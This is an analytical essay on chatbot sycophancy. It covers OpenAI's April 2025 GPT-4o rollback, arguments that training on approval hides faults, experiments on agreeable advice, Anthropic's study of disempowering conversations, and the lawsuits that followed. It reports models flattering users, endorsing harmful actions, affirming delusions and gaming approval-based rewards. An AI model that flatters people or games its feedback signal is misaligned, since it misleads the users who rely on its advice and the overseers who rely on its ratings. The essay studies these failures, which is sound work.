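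The opposing argument predates ChatGPT. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) are about AI systems far more powerful than GPT-4o and catastrophes much worse than bad advice, but their reasoning also applies to a chatbot that learns from approval.

Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, points out that trial and error can reveal which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't be used in the same way to help Bob decide whether he should vote for her, because his vote doesn't show whether she would help create the kind of society he wants. Christiano draws a similar contrast between making a person feel less uncertain and increasing their knowledge. A thumbs-up can show that an answer made someone feel more certain, but it is much weaker evidence that they learned anything true.

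Christiano expects that for a while people will recognise when a measure has gone wrong, improve it and add restrictions, which is roughly what OpenAI did after the April update. Eventually, he predicts, the systems will become too complex for people to judge, and there may be no clear point when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In a comment on the essay, he adds that even if people fail to solve the deeper problem, they will probably prevent "the most overt failures", since that is much easier.

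Carl Shulman, another AI researcher, was more optimistic about correction in a reply to Christiano. He expected that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo existing forms of manipulation, such as those caused by Facebook maximising clicks. By the same logic, a developer could use one model to look for sycophancy that users had missed in another, though this would depend on the first model's ability to detect what people don't.

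Wentworth is concerned that correcting some faults can hide the ones that remain. In his main analogy, a software executive worries about the number of errors on a dashboard and pays developers to reduce it. They fix some of the errors but stop the software from reporting others, so it fails silently. The dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before, and over time they probably have more, because the hidden faults don't get repaired.

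Wentworth argues that RLHF creates the same incentive. People systematically overlook some mistakes, and training on their judgements favours answers whose mistakes they overlook. This doesn't require a clever model or any intention to deceive. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, RLHF made wrong answers harder to reject, which supports this part of the argument.

Another of Wentworth's examples is leaded petrol, whose harm nobody had to hide. Lead made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test of the fuel would have confirmed this, but the harm to people became apparent only after decades of widespread use. If sycophantic advice gradually made people worse at judging their own conduct, a few days of A/B testing would miss it too.

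An obvious objection is that organisations have always given their staff reasons to hide problems, and civilisation has survived. Wentworth replies that important problems often come to light only after a disaster, and that past disasters were limited by what people could do at the time. That reply concerns human extinction, and a critic could reject it and still accept the more modest claim about sycophancy, which requires only that hidden faults last longer than visible ones.

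The April update is harder to reconcile with Wentworth's claim that training on approval hides faults, because adding a signal based on thumbs-up ratings probably helped produce the most conspicuous flattery ChatGPT had ever shown. The likely explanation is that training hides faults only from the people whose approval it uses. Many people who tried the update liked it, so their ratings didn't register the flattery as a fault. The critics who objected to it had little influence on the training score.

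This explanation makes the repair harder to interpret. Once a developer starts training against the flattery that critics pointed out, the training also rewards the model for satisfying those critics. The model might learn to give honest advice, or it might learn to avoid only the phrases that critics recognise, which is the outcome Adler warned about. Critics would have less to complain about in either case, so a drop in complaints wouldn't show which one the model had learned.

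Even so, feedback can be useful without being fast or complete. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback as well. The change didn't remove every incentive to recommend bad videos, but it shows that a company can change a measure after finding that it rewards the wrong thing. Correcting subtle sycophancy depends a lot on whether anyone notices it, and how soon.

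### What each reading predicts

Both readings predict that overt flattery will decline, because users can see it and companies find it embarrassing. A decline is therefore not evidence for one reading over the other.

If release and repair also work for subtle sycophancy, it should decline too, though probably more slowly. Some users would realise they had received bad advice, journalists and researchers would publish examples, and developers would add tests for what they had missed. Models would then endorse fewer bad plans and leave out fewer warnings, as judged by people other than the flattered users. OpenAI would probably also have repaired the sycophancy in the March version, even though that version caused no comparable outcry.

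If correction works only for failures people can see, complaints should fall after each repair, but independent measurements should show models endorsing bad plans about as often as before, or more often if training still rewards it. Users would keep rating those answers highly. Developers would correct subtle sycophancy mainly after a disaster, or after someone had deliberately measured it.

A decline in subtle sycophancy would therefore not answer the question by itself. The answer would also depend on whether ordinary users' feedback prompted the repair or a researcher went looking for a fault that users were rating highly.

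## Whether people notice and mark down subtle sycophancy

Users' ratings can lead a developer to correct subtle sycophancy only if users notice it and rate it below honest advice. We can't tell from the April update whether they do, because its flattery was overt. Cheng and colleagues tested much less conspicuous sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 participants, published in *Science* in March 2026.

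### How often models take the user's side

Before testing people, the researchers measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, along with seven open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model answered three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had also answered
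- the 2,000 Reddit posts mentioned earlier, whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

Models endorsed 47% of the harmful actions on which they took a clear position.

According to the abstract, AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this figure is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On the advice questions, people endorsed the action in 39% of the answers that took a clear position. Based on the counts Cheng and colleagues gave in the 2025 version, the models ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged about 87%, which is 48 points above the human figure and more than twice as high. A rate 49% higher than the human one would be only 58%. The Decoder also reads the published chart in percentage points, with individual models 38 to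 55 points above people.

The 49 is probably the average of the 48-point gap on advice, the 47% on harmful actions, and the 51% of Reddit posts in which models sided with the writer. If so, the calculation treats human endorsement of the harmful actions as zero, although the researchers did not collect human answers to those.

The advice figures also exclude answers that took no clear position, which were the majority. When all answers are counted, models openly endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and people about 12%. Models still did so about twice as often as people, but far less often than the 87% might suggest.

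Subtle sycophancy would mostly be among the answers left out, and those proved hard to classify. Two trained annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether an answer openly endorsed or rejected the user's action, but 49% of the time when they also had to tell implicit endorsement from neutrality. The annotators knew what to look for and worked from written definitions. A user with one answer and no definitions will probably find implicit endorsement harder to recognize.

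### What agreeable advice did to the people who read it

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from the Reddit forum. In one dilemma, someone announces a pregnancy to relatives at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage, and the sister-in-law finds out. Reddit readers had blamed the person who posted in all four cases, but GPT-4o had sided with that person.

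Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a critical reply that followed the Reddit verdict. The supportive reply about the pregnancy acknowledged that the sister-in-law was upset and told the user, "You handled the situation as cautiously as possible". It has none of the gushing praise of the April update, and it could pass for balanced advice. (The supportive replies came from the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.)

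In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had left someone out or interfered in a friend's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes. Half the participants talked to a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other half talked to a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers instructed both versions to be polite, respectful and empathetic, so participants could not tell them apart by tone.

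The agreeable version was realistic. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions at rates similar to the agreeable version's.

The table compares people who received agreeable replies with people who received critical ones, in the first imagined-dilemma experiment and the live experiment.

| Participants' ratings | Imagined dilemma (804 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
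|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the model's ability | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the model's integrity | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

For the real conflicts, this is about one point on a seven-point scale for feeling in the right, and half a point for willingness to repair. Repair meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour.

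The agreeable replies changed what participants wrote to someone else as well as how they rated themselves. Participants with imagined dilemmas wrote a message to the other person involved, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

The agreeable chatbot may have had this effect partly because it rarely mentioned the other person's perspective. In the live conversations, it did so in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the critical chatbot did. Participants could see that the chatbot was supportive, but to notice the omission they would have had to think of the other person's side on their own.

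On average, then, people rated the agreeable advice higher rather than marking it down. But the experiments compared it with advice from a chatbot that condemned everyone's conduct, including that of people who had done nothing wrong. An honest adviser would have supported some of the participants. Some of the 9% difference in rated quality may therefore be a reasonable penalty for unfair criticism. The criticism may also have made people feel less in the right than they had before the conversation, which would account for part of the 25%.

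A third, neutral group would have helped separate these effects. Cheng and colleagues found it hard to create one because participants often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is also a problem for developers, because a chatbot that avoids giving a verdict may still leave users feeling vindicated.

### Whether the tone gives it away

If people resist flattery when they recognise it, a more flattering tone should make agreeable advice less effective. One of the experiments came close to testing this. The researchers rewrote each reply in the voice of a close friend, keeping the verdict and the reasons the same. The agreeable reply about the pregnancy, for example, now began, "Hey there, you're definitely not in the wrong." Some participants read the rewritten version and others read the plainer original.

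Tone did not significantly change how strongly people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship, but it did affect how much they trusted the model. In the plain tone, people rated agreeable replies about 0.6 points higher than critical ones for integrity, on a scale from 0 to 7. In the friendly tone, that advantage almost disappeared.

Two other ratings followed the same pattern. The 2025 version's estimates imply that agreement raised rated quality by 0.64 points in the plain tone and 0.22 in the friendly one, and raised the likelihood of using the model again by 0.83 and 0.26, respectively. But only the result for integrity remained statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

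*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with a similar result. The participants trusted a sycophantic chatbot less when it was also very friendly, because so much agreement seemed inauthentic or manipulative.

These results suggest that people become somewhat suspicious of a flatterer whose tone is obviously flattering, but that the advice still influences them. They also suggest that a developer could get better ratings by making a chatbot less gushing without changing its verdicts. The evidence for that is thin, since it comes from four imagined dilemmas, and a friendly tone is much milder than the praise ChatGPT gave in April 2025.

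The remaining experiment varied who people thought had written the advice. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some of the 801 participants that another person had written them. People trusted the supposedly human replies more and rated them higher. But replies that agreed with them shifted their judgement of the dilemma by about the same amount whether they thought a person or an AI had written them, so trusting AI less did not protect them. Agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective.

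Some participants praised the agreeable chatbot for its objectivity, describing it as "fair" or as giving an "honest assessment". Cheng and colleagues found such remarks in 7% of participants' written reflections on the agreeable model and 8% of those on the critical one, which is not a significant difference.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. More than 90% of participants wrote nothing about objectivity in either case, and some may have recognised the bias without mentioning it. Participants learned about the manipulation only after giving their ratings, so the experiment can't show whether they would have rated the agreeable chatbot lower had they known. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once sycophancy becomes visible, much as people lose trust in a friend whose compliments turn out to be insincere.

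Personal conflicts have no correct answers to check replies against, so these experiments can't measure how many participants a reply misled. Wen and colleagues used questions about a passage, which did have correct answers, and evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers the model gave after RLHF.

### How users rate it in real conversations

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and they seldom face the consequences of the advice they get. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones. Mrinank Sharma also led the 2023 study of reward models and misconceptions.

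They were looking for what they call disempowerment potential, which a conversation has if it could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt the model's moral judgements in place of their own, or have them act in ways that don't reflect their values. The false beliefs category is the closest to sycophancy.

Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of problem, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

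Sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude could have distorted someone's beliefs. False precision, such as giving exact odds for something nobody can know, was second, and outright invention was rare. The beliefs at stake were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which cannot be known from only one side's account.

Some of this validation was so overt that a stranger would see the problem in a screenshot, as with the April update. Claude used the word "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or were prophets. But most users in conversations of this kind sought validation and built on it, and few tested whether it was true, so even overt sycophancy can evidently convince the person it is aimed at.

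The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations flagged for any of the three kinds of disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than others, and the pattern was consistent across subjects. If users had noticed these problems and disliked them, the share should have been smaller.

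Users were less forgiving when they could see that something had gone wrong. The researchers separately examined conversations that contained signs of actual harm:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| The user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| The user had taken on a moral judgement that was not their own | Well below average |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

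Some users in the last group had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. By contrast, most users who had adopted a false belief still held it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

This comparison is partly circular, because the researchers identified many of the harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Still, it fits the idea that people mark down the failures they recognise. It also shows how many failures ratings could miss, since someone who regrets a message may never return to that conversation to say so.

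The ratings have other weaknesses. Few people rate their conversations, and those who do may not be typical. The researchers also could not see how the same person would have rated a more candid reply. People may be more likely to give a thumbs-up after an emotional conversation, whatever the quality of the advice.

The share of rated conversations that were flagged grew over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of new Claude models, but the researchers do not attribute the rise to them. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations as models made fewer basic mistakes, which would increase the share of personal ones.

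### What a preference model made of such replies

Developers seldom use raw thumbs-up ratings as the only reward, so Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested whether a more carefully trained reward model would penalise these replies. They used a preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

They had Claude write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. The preference model picked the best reply from progressively larger groups, the same best-of-N method Shapira and colleagues used.

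The preference model chose disempowering replies at about the same rate regardless of group size. If it had penalised them, it would have chosen fewer as the groups grew. User ratings favoured disempowering conversations, so this result is better than the ratings would suggest. But training on this reward would do little to stop a model that already gave disempowering replies.

However, a "disempowering" reply was not necessarily sycophantic. When a user asked for a moral verdict, any direct verdict could count as disempowering, even an honest "you were wrong", but steering the user back to their own values did not. The model that graded the replies also sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference. The test shows that a reward model meant to promote honesty can still fail to discourage a related fault, but it doesn't measure how the preference model treats flattery.

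### The users who did catch it

Many users notice sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that users had worked out several ways to detect sycophancy.

Many users recognised stock praise. One complained that ChatGPT praised every technical question before answering it, and wanted it to just answer. Others relied on what they already knew. One start-up founder proposed business ideas with deliberately weak logic, and ChatGPT supported them anyway. Some users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had given praise. Some asked a question in several ways, or posed as a different person, and found that the answer changed to suit whoever was asking.

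These methods differ in how well they would work on subtle sycophancy. Looking for stock praise catches only the overt kind. Prior knowledge helps a founder who has planted a flaw, but someone who sincerely wants advice does not know where the flaw is. Asking another chatbot helps only if it has a different bias, but it may have the same one, since every model Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed users' actions far more often than people did.

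Checking for inconsistency looks more promising, because users don't need to know the right answer or recognize flattery. Someone who has quarrelled with their sister could start a new conversation and describe the quarrel from her side. If the chatbot supports whoever is speaking, its support is weak evidence that they are right. But this check takes effort, and users have to suspect the chatbot before they would try it.

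Some users realised only later that they had received bad advice. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT said the user's feelings were completely justified and praised the user's bravery in raising the matter. The user later decided that there had been no real conflict and that following the advice would have started one. If the user had followed it, the colleague might well have reacted angrily, making the advice look correct.

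The number of forum posts about sycophancy is almost no evidence of how many users it fooled, because only people who had noticed it could complain about it. The researchers made this selection stronger by searching for 73 terms related to sycophancy, such as agreeableness and flattery. If 1% of users noticed it and one in ten of those wrote a post, the forum would receive the same number of posts as if 50% noticed and one in 500 of those wrote one.

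Users who post online aren't always reliable judges either. One recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for agreeing too much. It is unclear whether this user meant the version that OpenAI withdrew or the one before it, but OpenAI's chief executive had complained that April that both were sycophantic.

### When people want affirmation

Some people who recognise the affirmation welcome it. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour, and 9.5% expressed negative feelings. These figures are rough because they come from matching words against a list of emotional terms. The small difference between them means little, but the positive comments were clearly more than a few exceptions.

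Many came from people who were dealing with trauma, had low self-esteem or had little support. They wrote that ChatGPT had helped them to recognise abuse, criticise themselves less or get through a crisis, and a few believed it had saved their lives. One commenter, who claimed to work in mental health, argued that GPT-4o did more than tell people they were wonderful. It might tell someone in severe depression that asking for help had taken courage, which may well be true.

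Another commenter compared ChatGPT's manner to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychotherapist Carl Rogers considered essential to effective therapy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also draw on Rogers, but for nearly the opposite purpose. They emphasise that he wanted people to recover the ability to sense their own values and act on them, and they worry that a chatbot's verdicts replace that ability. The two readings are compatible, because a therapist can accept a client without reservation and without agreeing that, say, the client's sister was to blame.

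Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to eliminate sycophancy entirely. They suggest that it may have a therapeutic use, under professional supervision, for people who need somewhere to talk without being judged. By the definitions used here, though, much of what these users valued would not be sycophancy, because the affirmation was warranted. It is not sycophantic, for example, to tell someone who has left an abusive partner that leaving was reasonable.

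A chatbot can't easily tell when affirmation is warranted. In some of the more serious cases in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's account. That could have given a user with an abusive partner the help that people on the forum described, but it could also have ended another user's good relationship, and both users might have given the conversation a thumbs-up.

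High ratings therefore do not prove harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm, and they acknowledge that the ratings could reflect people's lasting wish to defer to someone else. Confirmed cases of harm were rare, with users showing signs of having adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, which the researchers consider a lower bound. Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that Claude's influence on people's personal lives is helpful in the vast majority of cases. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the low rates of serious problems are consistent with it.

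Feeling more in the right is not always harmful. An agreeable chatbot might help people who blame themselves too readily, and Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, which involved ambiguous conflicts, presumably included some of them. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm, since Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong in each one. Even there, the researchers measured people's intentions minutes after they read the advice and did not check later whether any relationship suffered.

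Evidence that users benefit has the same weakness. In another analysis of Claude conversations, Anthropic found that people expressed themselves more positively as conversations about advice, coaching or counselling went on. Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of the coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. The improvement in mood may have come from good advice or from the lack of resistance, and it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

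Sharma, McCain and colleagues cite two longer-term randomised trials of AI use, one on relationships with AI and the other on personal advice from AI, which people readily followed. Neither trial found a clear long-term benefit to psychological health or well-being. To isolate the effect of affirmation over months, researchers could assign people to more agreeable or less agreeable chatbots and survey them again long after the conversations, preferably along with the people they had discussed.

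## What happened to the sycophancy that remained after the rollback

ChatGPT's history in 2025 offers a rougher version of such an experiment. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, but the March version that replaced it was also sycophantic, though less blatantly, and OpenAI kept it for months. Because both were versions of the same product from the same season, comparing them is the nearest thing to a test of how a developer handles sycophancy that doesn't embarrass it publicly.

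### A hundred more days

The March version was ChatGPT's default model from 27 March to 25 April 2025. It became the default again on 29 April and remained so until OpenAI rolled out GPT-5, which VentureBeat dates to 7 August. It was therefore the default for 29 days before the April update, which lasted about four days, and for 100 days after it.

On 29 April, OpenAI described the restored model as "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". That was a fair comparison with the update, but it could easily have led readers to think the problem was over. Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates also covered the March version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the sycophantic ones. Fortune reported at the time that the fault seemed to come from a series of updates.

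OpenAI may have made smaller changes during those 100 days, since it wrote that it was "actively testing new fixes". But Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe no correction to the default model before August.

OpenAI kept the March version for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. The April update had brought similar improvements, according to the release notes, but OpenAI gave them up to remove the lavish flattery. It would not give up the March gains to remove the milder flattery that remained, though it could presumably have restored the January version just as quickly.

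The March improvements may have been much larger, and OpenAI has not published figures that would settle this. The January version may also have been only slightly less sycophantic. Even so, OpenAI seems to have been willing to give up more to remove the sycophancy people were complaining about.

### The warnings

The sycophancy was older than either spring update. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who thought ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe. That month's update came out only on the 27th, so many of the emails probably concerned the previous version. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a GPT-4o version from November 2024 also gave supportive replies to people who were in the wrong.

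OpenAI did not see how common such conversations were because it was not looking for them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotionally vulnerable users since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested its responses to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

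In autumn 2024, OpenAI's own safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, the finding was a reason to distrust daily use as a sign that a model was good for people, a sign OpenAI relied on when it chose the April update.

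Outsiders began testing the restored model almost immediately. Before the rollback, according to Fortune, GPT-4o had enthusiastically encouraged a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". After it, CNN's Anna Stewart (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It replied that if she meant this metaphorically, "there could be ways to explore that", and added that there is no evidence that any human is a literal deity. Grok, a rival chatbot from Elon Musk's company, answered, "Nah, you're not a god".

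ChatGPT's answer was accurate and unlikely to draw public criticism. But its first half could have encouraged someone who had begun to believe they were divine to keep talking. The reporter held no such belief, so this one answer can't show how the model treated people who did, especially after hours of conversation.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had led the company's testing for dangerous capabilities. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025), published on 8 May, he asked what sycophancy tests would have shown if OpenAI had run them, and whether the rollback had solved the problem. In a brief on 30 July, eight days before GPT-5 came out, Georgetown Law was still asking whether the problem had been solved. It pointed to continuing sycophancy across the industry and cited the Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo, who thought a full solution would need substantial changes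 to how developers train models.

By then, OpenAI had said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. Such evaluations can stop a company from releasing another sycophantic model, but they do not require it to replace the model it is already running.

### What happened to users

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. In one case, ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits from another dimension. In another, it told a New York accountant that his world was a computer simulation. A recruiter in Toronto came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could break the internet, and ChatGPT urged him to alert national security agencies.

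A stranger shown a screenshot of these replies would have seen that they were not balanced advice. But the people who received them believed them, at least for a time, and someone who thinks they have made a great discovery sees nothing to report. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found something similar among Claude users, who gave above-average ratings to conversations in which they had adopted a false belief. The March version is therefore a better test of sycophancy that users don't report than of sycophancy that nobody could recognise.

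Chat logs record what ChatGPT wrote to these people, but they can't show what would have happened if the same people had talked to a more candid chatbot, or to none. Some people develop delusions every year for reasons unrelated to software, and with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, many would have been using it during crises that it did nothing to cause.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among that many people, the 50 cases journalists found are almost no evidence of whether the chatbot raised the rate. They also don't put an upper limit on the harm, because journalists can only count the people they find.

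Comparing versions would be more informative. If OpenAI ran the same analysis on conversations from June 2025 and found a much higher rate, that would be fairly good evidence that the March version had made matters worse. OpenAI would need to have kept enough of the old conversations, and to account for changes in who was using ChatGPT and for what.

The company and outside clinicians also disagree about how many people are at risk. Altman wrote that there could be serious problems "for a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

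The cases are also hard to assign to a version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries place them across the spring and summer but do not say how many people were using the March version. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April, before the rollback. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. Neither the April update nor the decision to restore the March version can explain his death, though his parents blame the product that OpenAI was running throughout.

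### What the courts have decided

Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, without saying that this caused Raine's death.

More suits followed, including one filed in December 2025 against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft by the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut. Police said that her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself in early August. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate alleges ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother.

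In its *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, the San Francisco Superior Court brought 12 cases together and paused them until a trial judge could take over. The lawyers who requested the coordination argued that ChatGPT fostered psychological dependency. They listed "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions" among its faults, along with a memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, pressure to keep talking and round-the-clock availability. A court could therefore find the product defective without deciding that sycophancy caused the harm.

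Some harms are harder to attribute to sycophancy than others. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents several plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, into bleak philosophical conversations "unprompted" before he died by suicide. If so, the chatbot introduced the harmful ideas itself, which is a different failure from agreeing with what a user already thought.

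The rulings so far have concerned procedure. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit brought for Soelberg's own estate because it did not overlap enough with the state litigation, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). By early August, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had approved a team of lawyers to lead the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

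Florida's attorney general filed a *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also present the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and build dependency. This allegation conflicts with OpenAI's statement that the April 2025 sycophancy was unintended.

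On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. None of these rulings decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

### What happened when OpenAI reduced the sycophancy

GPT-5 validated users less than GPT-4o did and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025 and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

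Many users were unhappy with GPT-5. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, describes a Reddit question-and-answer session with Altman that quickly filled with complaints about the model's tone and performance. Some users told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, it removed the option to choose GPT-4o. The next day, Altman announced that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan could keep using GPT-4o (post reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI soon put it back in the standard menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

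Users may not have wanted GPT-4o back only for its flattery, because the GPT-5 launch had gone wrong in other ways. Altman's post admitted that the system for choosing between models had broken down for part of the first day, so that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, nevertheless attributes GPT-4o's return to the backlash over GPT-5's colder manner.

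People can also want a warm chatbot without wanting bad advice, since a chatbot can kindly tell someone that their plan will fail. But GPT-4o's users could not choose its warmth without its tendency to agree, so OpenAI restored both.

As in April, the change was sudden enough for users to notice. This helps explain why OpenAI heard much more about the new model being too cold than about its predecessor being steadily too agreeable for months.

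By mid-October, Altman was saying that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be more like a friend again. Users could choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" the same month. He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

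A company can pursue that goal honestly, for example by making its product faster or more capable. But the April update had also done well on daily use, so the target rewarded OpenAI for usage that sycophancy is known to increase.

On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o's style and warmth had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Given those improvements, and with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, the company no longer saw a need to keep it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed the model from ChatGPT on that date, although outside developers could still build products on it.

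The figure of 0.1% may understate how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI brought the model back only for paying users and did not say whether the percentage counts everyone else. If one user in 20 pays, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

OpenAI did not mention sycophancy as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. The company said it retired the model because newer ones had the qualities people liked about it. Users' preference for the newer models can't show whether they learned GPT-4o's warmth without its habit of agreeing, so that has to be measured separately.

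### How fair the comparison is

OpenAI's response times differ greatly across the three episodes.

| What was wrong | When OpenAI's leaders knew | What OpenAI did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The April update flattered users lavishly | By 26 April 2025 | Began restoring the March version on 28 April | About 2 days |
| The March version was sycophantic too | By 28 April, when Altman criticised "the last couple of" updates | Replaced it as the default with GPT-5 on 7 August | 101 days |
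| Users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o | 7 or 8 August | Promised GPT-4o to Plus users on 8 August | About 1 day |

OpenAI acted fastest when many users were complaining, whether they wanted less flattery or more warmth. But part of the difference in speed came from which models were available. OpenAI had a suitable model ready in both of the quick cases, whereas replacing the March version without losing its abilities meant finishing a new one. GPT-5 was also a major new model that OpenAI would have released eventually even without complaints about sycophancy, so the 101 days reflect the wait for the next big launch as much as the time needed for a repair.

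The March version of GPT-4o was also less sycophantic than the one OpenAI rolled back, though nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much. A company might reasonably fix a serious fault at once and leave a milder one until its next model.

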